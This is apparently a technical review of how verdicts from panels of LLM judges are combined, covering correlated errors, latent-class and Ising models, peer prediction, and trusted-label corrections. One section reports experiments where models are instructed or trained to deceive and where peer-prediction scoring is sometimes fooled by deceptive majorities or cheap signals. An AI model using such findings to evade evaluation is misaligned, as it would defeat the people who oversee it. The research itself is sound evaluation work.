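Judges can also share a general bias, such as a tendency to accept what they check. The 14 judges in *Beyond Consensus* checked feedback on students' Python programs. Most of them accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so their overall accuracy still looked good.

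A shared tendency to miss errors does not by itself violate conditional independence, because the Dawid–Skene model can give every judge a low rate of catching them. But these judges also missed the same items. If each had independently caught a random 25% of the invalid feedback, only about 2% of it would have escaped all 14, not the 26% mentioned earlier. Some invalid items were obvious to most of the judges, but nearly all the judges missed much of the rest. As a result, a majority vote caught 19% of the invalid items, compared with about 4% if the judges had been independent. A rule that rejects an item after four objections caught 31%, compared with about 48% under independence.

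### Do judges from different companies help?

The evidence conflicts on whether shared errors come mainly from a shared developer, in which case choosing judges from several companies would solve much of the problem. On the larger of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy, and a shared architecture added another 7.6 points. On the smaller leaderboard, a shared company added only 2.2 points. Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.44 within companies and 0.39 between them, but only two of the 36 pairs came from the same company. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

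Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, measured the coupling between judges, meaning how strongly two judges tend to vote together after allowing for the truth and for the other judges. When the judges assessed whether comments were toxic, the average coupling within a company ranged from 0.44 to 0.57, compared with 0.30 between companies. When they assessed summaries, the average was 0.32 among Anthropic's models but 0.10 among DeepSeek's, slightly below the average of 0.11 between companies. The researchers conclude that couplings are "consistently" higher within a company, but the DeepSeek result on summaries contradicts this.

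Part of the conflict comes from how "family" is defined. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, studied 13 AI agents built on five base models, with different instructions, sizes or search tools. On one benchmark, grouping the agents by how often they agreed reproduced the base-model families exactly. Agents that run on the same model are much more closely related than two separately trained models from the same company.

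Choosing one judge per company removes the most closely related models, but strong models from different companies still share errors. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the seven remaining judges were worth 1.93 votes, compared with 2.09 for an average set of seven from the same panel. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

### Grouping judges that err together

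Since developers can't avoid shared errors by choosing judges carefully, several methods try to estimate these errors from the judges' verdicts. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) adds a layer of hidden answers to the Dawid–Skene model. Each group of judges has its own hidden answer to every item, and each judge gives a noisy copy of its group's answer. In this model, the groups' answers are independent given the truth, and judges in the same group are independent given their group's answer.

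The method first has to find the groups. If all judges were conditionally independent, every covariance would be a product of one number per judge, so for any four judges

cᵢⱼ cₖₗ = cᵢₗ cₖⱼ.

Jaffe and colleagues calculate how far each pair of judges departs from this equation, using every possible choice of the other two, and group the pairs with large departures. They then apply the spectral meta-learner within each group to estimate its hidden answer, and again across the groups to estimate the truth.

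The previous section's example had four honest judges and three copiers of a convention that is right on 90% of items. For two copiers and two honest judges, one side of the equation is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.23 and the other is 0.384 × 0.384 = 0.15, and this difference reveals the dependence. If the method recognises the copiers as one group and treats the honest judges as separate sources, the copiers decide the result only when the honest judges split two against two. On items where the convention is wrong, the best vote under this model is right 82% of the time, compared with 52% for a majority vote and 23% for the spectral meta-learner.

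This gain depends on knowing which group to treat as copiers, which cannot be inferred from the verdicts alone. If the method instead puts all the honest judges in one group and all the copiers in another, its second stage has only two hidden answers to compare, too few to determine reliability.

Jaffe and colleagues tested the method on about a hundred programs that detect cancer mutations. Its balanced error on three datasets was 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8%, compared with 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3% for a method that assumed independence. The latter did no better when given every program's true accuracy, so the gain came from finding the groups and not from better estimates of accuracy. In simulations with 20 judges, the method began to fail when more than six of them belonged to the same correlated group. Balasubramanian and colleagues also doubt that language models fall into separate groups, because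 their training data, architectures and instructions overlap in many ways.

### Discounting judges that agree

Berti-Equille's method, BP-TD, handles groups more simply. It groups agents by their known base models or by how often they agree, then gives each agent a weight of one divided by the size of its group, so that each group counts as about one vote. The first round is an ordinary vote with these weights. Later rounds also estimate each agent's accuracy, much as in the Dawid–Skene model, by passing estimates back and forth between agents and questions. This resembles belief propagation, which gives the method its name. For the three judges at the start of this section, the weights reduce the combined odds from 64:1 (4 × 4 × 4) to 4:1, which is correct if the judges always vote alike.

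Berti-Equille tested the method on 160 questions from MMLU. Six of the 13 agents ran on Llama 3.2 and were right 43–49% of the time, while four ran on Qwen 2.5 and were right 76–83% of the time. A majority vote answered 62.4% of the questions correctly, the Dawid–Skene model 50.0% and BP-TD 71.6%. The Dawid–Skene model treated the Llama agents' agreement as evidence of accuracy and ranked the weakest agents as the most reliable. Its answers matched the Llama agents' most common answer on 98.8% of the questions. On 10,000 questions, BP-TD's lead over a majority vote was smaller, at 70.7% against 67.4%.

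This panel suited the method because its largest group was also its weakest. Berti-Equille varied the panel to see how much this mattered. On MMLU, discounting by base model beat a majority vote in 98% of random panels whose largest group was weaker than the rest. When the largest group was the most accurate, discounting lost in 84% of random panels because it discounted good votes. Berti-Equille also tried two statistics that might distinguish these cases without labels, but across all the benchmarks, neither did much better than guessing.

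Discounting agents for making the same mistakes, rather than for giving the same answers, can fail when many agents are wrong together. BP-TD has an option that does this, using its current estimate of the truth to decide what counts as a mistake. A large group that votes alike determines that estimate, so BP-TD treats the group's shared mistakes as correct answers and doesn't discount them. Ordinary calibration has the same circularity, but with existing labels in place of the panel's consensus. Berti-Equille added agents that always gave the same wrong answer to a set of science questions. Once these agents formed a majority, the shared-mistake option was right only about 46% of the time, while discounting by base model stayed at about 86%.

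### Modelling pairs of judges

Ising models, which physicists developed to describe magnets, don't require separate groups. Each judge j has a tendency hⱼ to give a positive verdict, and each pair of judges has a coupling Wⱼₖ. Balasubramanian and colleagues write verdicts as 1 or 0 and assume that, for a given truth,

ln P(verdicts) = constant + Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ,

where the second sum runs over all pairs. A positive coupling makes it more likely that both judges give a positive verdict.

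If the couplings between judges are the same for truly positive and truly negative items, the pair terms cancel when we compare the two classes using Bayes' rule. The best rule is then still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for the couplings. If the couplings differ between the classes, agreement between judges is also evidence about the true label. Suppose two judges both vote "positive" on 45% of truly negative items but on only 10% of truly positive ones. Two "positive" votes then multiply the odds that the item is negative by 4.5, although a majority vote would count both as support for "positive".

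Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that this can matter however large the panel is. In their extreme case, every judge votes "positive" half the time in both classes, so a single verdict carries no information about the class. But the judges nearly all vote alike in one class and not in the other. A method that assumes independence can do no better than always choosing the more common class, while the best rule's error rate approaches zero as the panel grows. The effective-vote formula therefore describes only what averaging can achieve, and Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme could extract a third vote does not rule out methods that use the pattern of agreement.

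On real tasks, the Ising models labelled more items correctly than a weighted vote that assumed independence.

| Task | Independent judges | Same couplings in both classes | Different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of search results | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Accuracy of summaries | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The result for summaries is the most reliable, because the false summaries contain deliberate factual errors. The toxicity labels are only the majority opinion of human annotators. The proofs assume that the couplings are known, and Balasubramanian and colleagues have not shown that their fitting procedure finds the right ones.

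Estimating the couplings requires a lot of data. With five judges, the version with different couplings has 31 unknowns, and the verdicts provide exactly 31 independent numbers, so a smaller panel provides too few. Having enough numbers doesn't guarantee a usable answer. Medical statisticians use a model with the same mathematical form, and Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested it on simulated diagnostic tests. It was much more accurate than assuming independence when they specified which tests were dependent. When the model had to identify the dependent pairs, it did reasonably well if only one class contained them, but in more complex cases the calculation often failed to converge.

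### Separating quality from style

Judges may make the same mistakes because they all give higher scores for the same irrelevant feature, such as length. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each judge's score as a mixture of the response's true quality and other hidden factors that affect several judges. It starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows which judges remain related after accounting for all the others. It then splits this matrix into one part for a few direct links between particular judges and another for the influence of the hidden factors on all of them.

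For numerical scores, CARE assumes that the strongest hidden factor is quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that factor. For yes/no verdicts, it divides the judges into three nearly independent groups. It then estimates how the judges behave for each combination of quality and the irrelevant factor, using three-way products of their verdicts that are similar to the three-way covariances in the previous section.

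Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small language models. CARE had the lowest average error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The largest reported improvement was 26.8% over a majority vote, and on the same dataset CARE improved on a plain average by about 9%. For yes/no verdicts and preferences, the version with three groups beat every older method on five of six datasets. On peer reviews of research papers, one hidden factor had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, so CARE had apparently detected the models' preference for long reviews. But if the human raters also preferred long reviews, removing this factor would lower CARE's agreement with their ratings even as its estimates of quality improved.

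The assumption about the strongest factor fails in the example with three copiers. There, the strongest factor leans towards the copiers, as the cartel theorem predicts, so the rule would give them too much weight. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a few human ratings to identify quality when the assumption is in doubt. CARE also did not reliably improve accuracy for Berti-Equille's agents. It answered 58.0% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 62.4% for a majority vote, and 68.3% of the TruthfulQA questions, compared with 65.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Because some of those agents gave identical answers, Berti-Equille had to adjust the covariance calculation before CARE would run.

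### Errors that everyone shares

All these methods need some sources that don't share the error. Suppose instead that every judge and the existing label follow the same convention, apart from independent random slips. Let C be the convention's answer to an item and vⱼ the verdict of source j. The probability of any combination of verdicts is then

P(v₁, …, v_R) = Σ P(C = c) × P(v₁ | C = c) × … × P(v_R | C = c),

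where the sum runs over the possible answers c. The truth doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

The judges would give the same verdicts with the same frequencies whether the convention is always right or wrongly rejects every correct fraction. A rule that uses only the verdicts must therefore give the same answers in both cases, and its answers on the fractions can be right in only one. Adding more items, more judges that follow the convention, or a model that judges each item directly but learned the same convention does not help.

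Shared mistakes also affect estimates of accuracy. The previous section used covariances to estimate the accuracy of the existing labels and of judges E and F. Those figures measure how often each source agrees with whatever the three have in common, which may not be the truth.

| Items on which the shared convention is right | Accuracy of existing labels | Accuracy of judge E | Accuracy of judge F |
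|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| 90% | 82% | 86% | 78% |
| 70% | 66% | 68% | 64% |

All three rows produce the same covariances if the sources' slips are independent of whether the convention is right. Every source is better than chance in every row, so the usual assumption that sources beat chance does not rule out any row. Judge E is the most accurate in all three, so the ranking holds even though the accuracy levels differ. But correcting the labels with E's verdicts would remove only random slips and leave the convention's errors in place.

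Jaffe and colleagues mention the mathematical reason in a remark about their own model. If all judges belong to a single group and the group's hidden answer is the truth, their model is identical to Dawid and Skene's. Judges who independently copy one flawed source can therefore fit the Dawid–Skene model as well as judges who independently track the truth.

### Different accuracies from the same verdicts

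The same difficulty appears when judges share no convention but find the same items hard. Suppose three judges each have an independent 90% chance of being right on every item. They will be unanimous on 73% of items. Now suppose the judges are always right on 64% of items and each guess at random on the other 36%. Their accuracy falls to 82%, but they are still unanimous on 73% of items. If positive and negative items are equally common, every combination of verdicts has the same frequency in both cases. Yet a unanimous verdict is wrong about 0.1% of the time in the first case and 6% in the second.

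With a fourth judge, we could tell these two cases apart, but more flexible models could still fit the new data equally well. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) shows, for medical tests, that assuming the wrong kind of dependence biases estimates of sensitivity, specificity and how common the disease is. With few tests, the usual measures of fit may not reveal which kind of dependence is correct.

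They compared two plausible models, which Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021) explain in detail in *Latent Class Analysis*. One assumes that patients with the same disease status still vary continuously in how likely they are to test positive. The other assumes that the tests always classify some patients correctly and can make mistakes only on the rest, much like the second case above. The two models can give substantially different accuracies for the same tests, but they are typically very hard to tell apart statistically with ten or fewer tests, and most panels of AI judges have ten or fewer members.

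Assuming conditional independence doesn't avoid the choice of model, because independence is itself an assumption about how the judges err. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas for estimating the accuracy of three tests from their agreement, and concludes that the formulas "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. Okkaoglu and colleagues add that checking where the independent model fits badly, the usual way to look for dependence, does not reliably identify which tests are dependent. However, according to the US National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, Albert and Dodd later found that knowing the true answer for even a small percentage of cases made their accuracy estimates insensitive to the choice of model.

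## Can judges be scored on information instead of agreement?

The methods described so far rate a judge mainly by how well its verdicts match labels or other judges' verdicts. Peer prediction, which economists developed for product reviews and surveys, instead rewards people for answers that help predict other people's answers. In principle, a judge scored this way can do well with a verdict that most other judges reject.

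### Rewarding the surprising answer

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) begins with a problem with paying reviewers to agree. Suppose half of all products are good, and buyers are satisfied with 85% of good products and 45% of poor ones. A dissatisfied buyer concludes that the product is probably poor, but that the next buyer still has a 0.54 probability of being satisfied. If the reward is for matching the next review, the dissatisfied buyer can expect a higher reward for falsely reporting "satisfied".

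The method turns each report into a forecast of the next review and scores it by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. An honest report of dissatisfaction becomes a forecast that the next reviewer has a 54% chance of reporting satisfaction, with an expected score of 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69. A false report of satisfaction raises the forecast to 71%, with an expected score of 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their report while everyone else stays honest. But the organiser has to know these probabilities in advance.

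*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a method that removes this requirement by asking respondents for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if few people gave it.

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) used the same comparison to look for the truth. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). In their simplified model, 60% of people say yes, but 90% would if Philadelphia really were the capital. Respondents know both percentages but not which one applies. If they start out thinking both cases are equally likely, then by Bayes' rule those who vote yes should expect 78% yes votes, and those who vote no should expect 66%.

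| Answer | Actual votes | Average prediction | Log of actual / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 73% | −0.20 |
| No | 40% | 27% | +0.40 |

"No" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct even though most people voted against it. Across 490 real questions, choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, and 48% fewer on state capitals.

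The surprisingly popular rule can also correct some shared biases. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals whether paintings were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 painting, an individual professional was correct about 30% of the time, but the majority was correct only 10% of the time. Every professional knows that expensive paintings are rare, and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for each voter. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. This works because the people who avoid the bias expect to be outnumbered. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence misleads everyone, the answer that fits it best may still be wrong.

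### Surprise and panels of language models

*Beyond Majority Voting* adapts the surprisingly popular rule to language models. It calculates the models' predictions of each other's answers instead of asking for them, by counting how often in the past one model gave a particular answer when another model gave a particular answer. The paper proves that if the models err independently, the rule favours the correct answer less strongly, on average, than a majority vote does.

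Suppose two models always answer yes/no questions correctly and two others guess. A quarter of the time, both guessers are wrong and the vote is tied. The two accurate models always agree, so their agreement is predictable, and the rule discounts it and picks the wrong answer. The paper's alternative, inverse surprising popularity, picks the right answer by comparing the votes with those that would have been predicted if the other models had given the opposite answers.

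For yes/no questions in random order, both rules reduce to weighted votes. If c̄ is a model's average covariance with the other models, its weight is

1 − c̄ under surprising popularity, and

1 + c̄ under the inverse rule.

In the example, c̄ is 1/3 for the accurate models and 0 for the guessers, so the inverse rule favours models that vary together, much as the spectral meta-learner does. Another version estimates each model's accuracy from the same pairwise frequencies and converts it into a log-odds weight. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a panel of four models.

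| Task | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Estimated accuracies | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses (UltraFeedback) | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Dropout from a health programme (ARMMAN) | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

The paper also examined 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. Using estimated accuracies raised the score from 17.2% to 24.8%, but that is no better than guessing among four options.

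Both versions can count a shared convention as accuracy. In the earlier example of four honest judges and three copiers, estimating accuracies from the pairwise frequencies gives each copier about 1.6 times the weight of an honest judge, so the copiers outvote the honest judges. The inverse rule's weights differ by only 7%, and it gives the same verdicts as a majority vote.

### Source, target and expert

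The methods above need answers that can be counted. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extended peer prediction to free-form text. The participants are the models under evaluation, and a separate language model, called the expert, does the predicting. In each round, one participant is the source and another is the target. The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

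where P is the probability that the expert assigns. Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2 before seeing the source's answer. If the source's answer raises this to 0.5, the source earns ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source loses 0.69, and if it changes nothing, the score is zero.

To obtain these probabilities, Qiu and colleagues show the expert three earlier questions with both participants' answers, followed by the new question and the source's answer. They then calculate the probability the expert assigns to the target's exact text as the continuation. They repeat the calculation without the source's answers and take the difference. Every participant takes each role in turn, and its final score combines all its rounds as a source. The experts can also earn scores for accurate forecasts. No step uses a label or asks the expert which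 answer is better.

In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues explain the intuition with a geometry puzzle from a 1982 American college entrance exam, whose setter got it wrong. How many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? The obvious answer is 3 and the correct answer is 4. Someone who knows why it is 4 can guess that many people will say 3, but someone who believes it is 3 is unlikely to predict that others will say 4.

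### What the theorems promise

The first theorem assumes that each participant has one private answer, and that all participants and experts share the same prior, meaning the same beliefs about how likely each combination of private answers is. If everyone is honest, a source's expected score against one target is the mutual information between their answers,

I(S; T) = E[log P(T | S) − log P(T)],

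which measures how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about T. A source that distorts its answer cannot add information about the target, only keep it or lose it. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any participant more.

Other equilibria can produce the same scores. If all participants swapped "right" and "wrong" and the expert knew it, their verdicts would carry just as much information. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone answers at random and scores zero, because no report helps predict a random one.

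Models trained on different data won't share a prior, so the second theorem lets priors vary, provided that participants' and experts' priors are independent draws from the same population. It applies to a version of the method that averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. It requires at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

participants, and as many experts. I₀ limits how much one participant's answer can change the log-probability of another's, L₀ limits how far two priors can differ on the log-probability of an answer, and |A| is the number of possible answers. With probability 1 − δ, no participant can then expect to gain more than ε by misreporting.

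For four possible answers, I₀ + L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 720 participants and 720 experts. Smaller groups may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover the experiments below, most of which used a few participants and a single expert. The second theorem also doesn't show that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest payoff.

### Weak experts and strong participants

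Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To reverse the damage, they then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. The participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the grades of an ordinary judge with either 0.135 billion or 7 billion parameters. Because three of the four participants were honest, the experiment doesn't show what happens without an honest majority.

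In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues instructed the same model to act as both honest and deceptive participants, and measured how well the scores distinguished the two. Ordinary judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues argue that a capable expert can predict the target's answer unaided, while a weak one depends on the source, so an honest source helps the weak expert more and a deceptive one harms it more.

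Size was not the only factor. An expert with 0.36 billion parameters scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model above the deceptive copy on 80% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter expert did equally well on a model about a fifth of its size. But in one pairing, a 3-billion-parameter expert favoured the deceptive copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on more than half of the questions.

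Telling honest answers from deceptive ones is also easier than telling correct answers from sincere mistakes. The next table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
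| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than incorrect ones. Qiu and colleagues reply that correlations with a yes/no outcome are always low, and that a model's average score in a subject correlates at 0.50 with its accuracy there. That explains why the correlations are small but not why some are negative. The averages also combine very different results across subjects, with correlations of about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

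The choice of expert therefore matters a lot. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the best. If those answers contain systematic errors, choosing an expert this way is circular in the same way as choosing a judge by its agreement with labels.

### False beliefs and cheap signals

The theorems concern whether participants report what they believe, and their beliefs may be false. Suppose that half of all items are positive and that a labelling convention is right on 90% of all items. Judge G always follows the convention, and judge H is always right. The other participants follow the convention, except that each departs from it at random on 10% of items. The expert knows these rates but can't recognise the items on which the convention is wrong.

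| | Agreement with each other participant | Expected score per target |
|---|---|---|
| Judge G, always follows the convention | 90% | 0.37 |
| Judge H, always right | 82% | 0.22 |

The judge with the false belief scores higher than the perfect one. A written explanation might narrow the gap, because an expert that reads why most judges will reject a correct fraction can predict the rejection better than one that sees only a verdict. If H also shared the convention, the scores would not reveal the error, as with any mistake that all judges make.

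If judge H knows both the convention and the truth, it can raise its score from 0.22 to 0.37 by reporting the convention's answer. The first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes each participant has only one private answer to report or distort.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this is a general problem. Their example is students grading one another's essays. A student has to read an essay carefully to judge its quality, but can see its length and grammatical mistakes at a glance. If all students grade by length, their grades predict one another well and take no effort.

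Their proof covers any method that calculates rewards from participants' reports alone, without prior information about how the signals are distributed. If such a method could elicit either of two signals, one must earn at least as much as the other. That signal could be one that is easy to observe, and the other could be quality. The method can't distinguish them, so everyone does at least as well by reporting the easy signal, and strictly better if judging quality takes effort. The same argument appears to apply to AI judges, which could coordinate on a response's length or confident tone.

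*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which participants in a simple peer prediction game soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. People with no financial reason to be truthful were more honest. Gao and colleagues note that other experiments found truthful reporting, so the evidence from human participants is mixed.

One reply is to use the cheap signal. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) describes a method by Kong and Schoenebeck that pays careful participants for correctly predicting the cheap signals that careless ones report. The method assumes that careful participants can see everything the careless ones see. In *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, Lu and Kong propose a correction for academic reviewing, where author identity or proof length can bias ratings.

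To check whether their method merely rewards similarity to an honest majority, Qiu and colleagues used participants from different model families, half of them honest and half deceptive. They again found that weaker experts resisted deception better. They found the same with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive.

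Larger numbers of deceptive participants did cause failures. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, a participant did better on average by switching from deception to honesty, even when three of the four were deceptive. The deceptive participants had instructions to lie convincingly but not to coordinate their lies, and neither theorem covers collusion.

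Another difficulty, according to the slides, is that a participant earns nothing for reporting something that only it knows and that has no bearing on what the others will say. A judge could be in this position if it alone notices a mistake in an answer key. Qiu and colleagues propose large and varied groups to address both private knowledge and collusion, but call these measures "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

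Gao and colleagues' remedy is to compare a random sample of reports with trusted ones. Participants earn a reward for agreeing with the trusted report if there is one, and a fixed payment if there isn't. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, adding the peer prediction methods they examined to these checks doesn't reduce the number of trusted reports needed, and can increase it.

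## How far do a few trusted answers go?

The random checks that Gao and colleagues recommend require trusted answers, which are answers verified by some means other than the labelling process under examination. Trusted answers are expensive, so a developer may have only a few hundred of them alongside many thousands of automated verdicts. Two standard formulas use the small set to correct the model's failure rate as estimated from the large one, but they don't identify which answers are wrong.

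### Two corrections

In an invented example, a judge flags 1,800 of 10,000 answers as failures. The developer also has trusted verdicts on a random sample of 500 other answers from the same model, and runs the judge on those too.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly failed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Truly fine | 45 | 405 | 450 |

The judge catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the good answers. Call these rates s and f. If a share θ of all answers fail, the judge should flag a share q = sθ + f(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

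θ = (q − f) / (s − f).

With q = 0.18, the estimated failure rate is 0.08/0.70, or 11.4%.

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses the trusted sample to measure the judge's bias. In that sample, the judge flags 17% of the answers but only 10% fail, so its flag rate is seven points too high. Subtracting seven points from the judge's 18% flag rate on the larger set gives an estimated failure rate of 11%.

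This second method assumes nothing about how the judge errs, but the trusted answers must be a random sample of the answers being evaluated. The Rogan–Gladen formula also works with a sample that contains extra failures, if the judge's two error rates are the same in that sample as in the rest of the answers.

When the error rates come from the same trusted sample, both estimates have the form

trusted failure rate + λ × (judge's flag rate on the large set − its flag rate on the trusted sample)

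and differ only in λ. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the λ with the smallest variance. It is the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the truth, divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts, with a small adjustment for the sizes of the two sets.

| Method | λ | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted answers alone | 0 | 10.0% | ±2.6 |
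| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 0.43 | 10.4% | ±2.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 1 | 11.0% | ±2.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.43 | 11.4% | ±4.0 |

In this example, the Rogan–Gladen formula and plain prediction-powered inference both give less precise estimates than the 500 trusted answers alone. Those answers measure the judge's errors only roughly, and a large λ magnifies that imprecision. With the best λ, the judge helps about as much as another 210 trusted answers would.

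### A factor of two at best

Dorner and colleagues prove that unlimited verdicts from an automated judge can multiply the effective number of trusted answers by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. This limit applies to any unbiased method that uses only the judge's yes/no verdicts. In the example, ρ² is 0.31, so the limit is 1.45.

The main theorem applies when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are. In that case, ρ² is at most one half, so the developer still needs at least half as many trusted answers as without a judge.

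Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge flags 20 of them, including all 10 wrong ones. The judge is then also right 90 times out of 100. All 80 answers it passes are correct, but so are half of the 20 it flags, and only trusted answers can reveal that proportion. Adding the judge's verdicts to a set of trusted answers can improve the estimate of the model's accuracy by at most as much as having 1.8 times as many trusted answers. No judge that errs at least as often as this model can exceed that factor.

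A more accurate judge can save more. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 20. The theorem therefore matters most for the newest models, which are often better than any available judge, and least for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

A judge that usually agrees with the truth may not reduce the number of trusted answers needed. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts a random 95% of its answers judges 90.5% of all the answers correctly, but doesn't reduce the number of trusted answers needed at all.

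Dorner and colleagues also measured the factor on real benchmarks. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when the strongest models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts comparing chatbot responses, it always stayed below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts raised the factor, but not above two for the best models.

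Choi and colleagues tested newer models with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using eight models to judge one another's answers in 56 pairings. Only six pairings needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample directly, and on a benchmark with images none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as using no judge. These results are evidence against the formula as much as against the judges, because with the best λ a judge never increases the variance.

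### Spending a limited label budget

Choosing which answers to check can also save labels. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled randomly from each group. With 200 labels, the typical error in their estimate of the model's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when they took equal numbers from each. A plain random sample would have given an error of about 2.8 points. Grouping by confidence therefore helped slightly when the sampling was proportional, even though confidence was a poor guide to whether any one answer was right.

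A developer with a panel of judges must also use the labels to decide how to combine the judges' verdicts. Li reports that on RewardBench, a panel of all 104 judges needed 75 labels to reach a prediction loss for which the best five needed more than 300.

However, Li's loss figures are hard to reconcile with the panels' accuracy. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of responses, the full panel has an average logarithmic loss of 0.016 after calibration. Every wrong choice has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so the panel can be wrong on at most 2.3% of pairs. Before calibration, the same panel chose the wrong response 26% of the time, and adjusting its probabilities would not normally reduce errors that much. Until someone explains the difference, the saving in labels is uncertain.

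The number of available labels also affects which voting rule to choose. On four benchmarks with different numbers of labels, *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* compared rules that treat each pattern of verdicts separately with simpler ones, such as weighted votes. The simpler rules had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and in 11 of those 16 the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

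Treating each pattern of verdicts separately worked better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on a particular combination of six verdicts. The squared error there fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the number of labels grew and every pattern appeared among them. The paper's suggested default is to use a quarter of the labels to rank the judges, half to fit the candidate rules and a quarter to choose between those rules.

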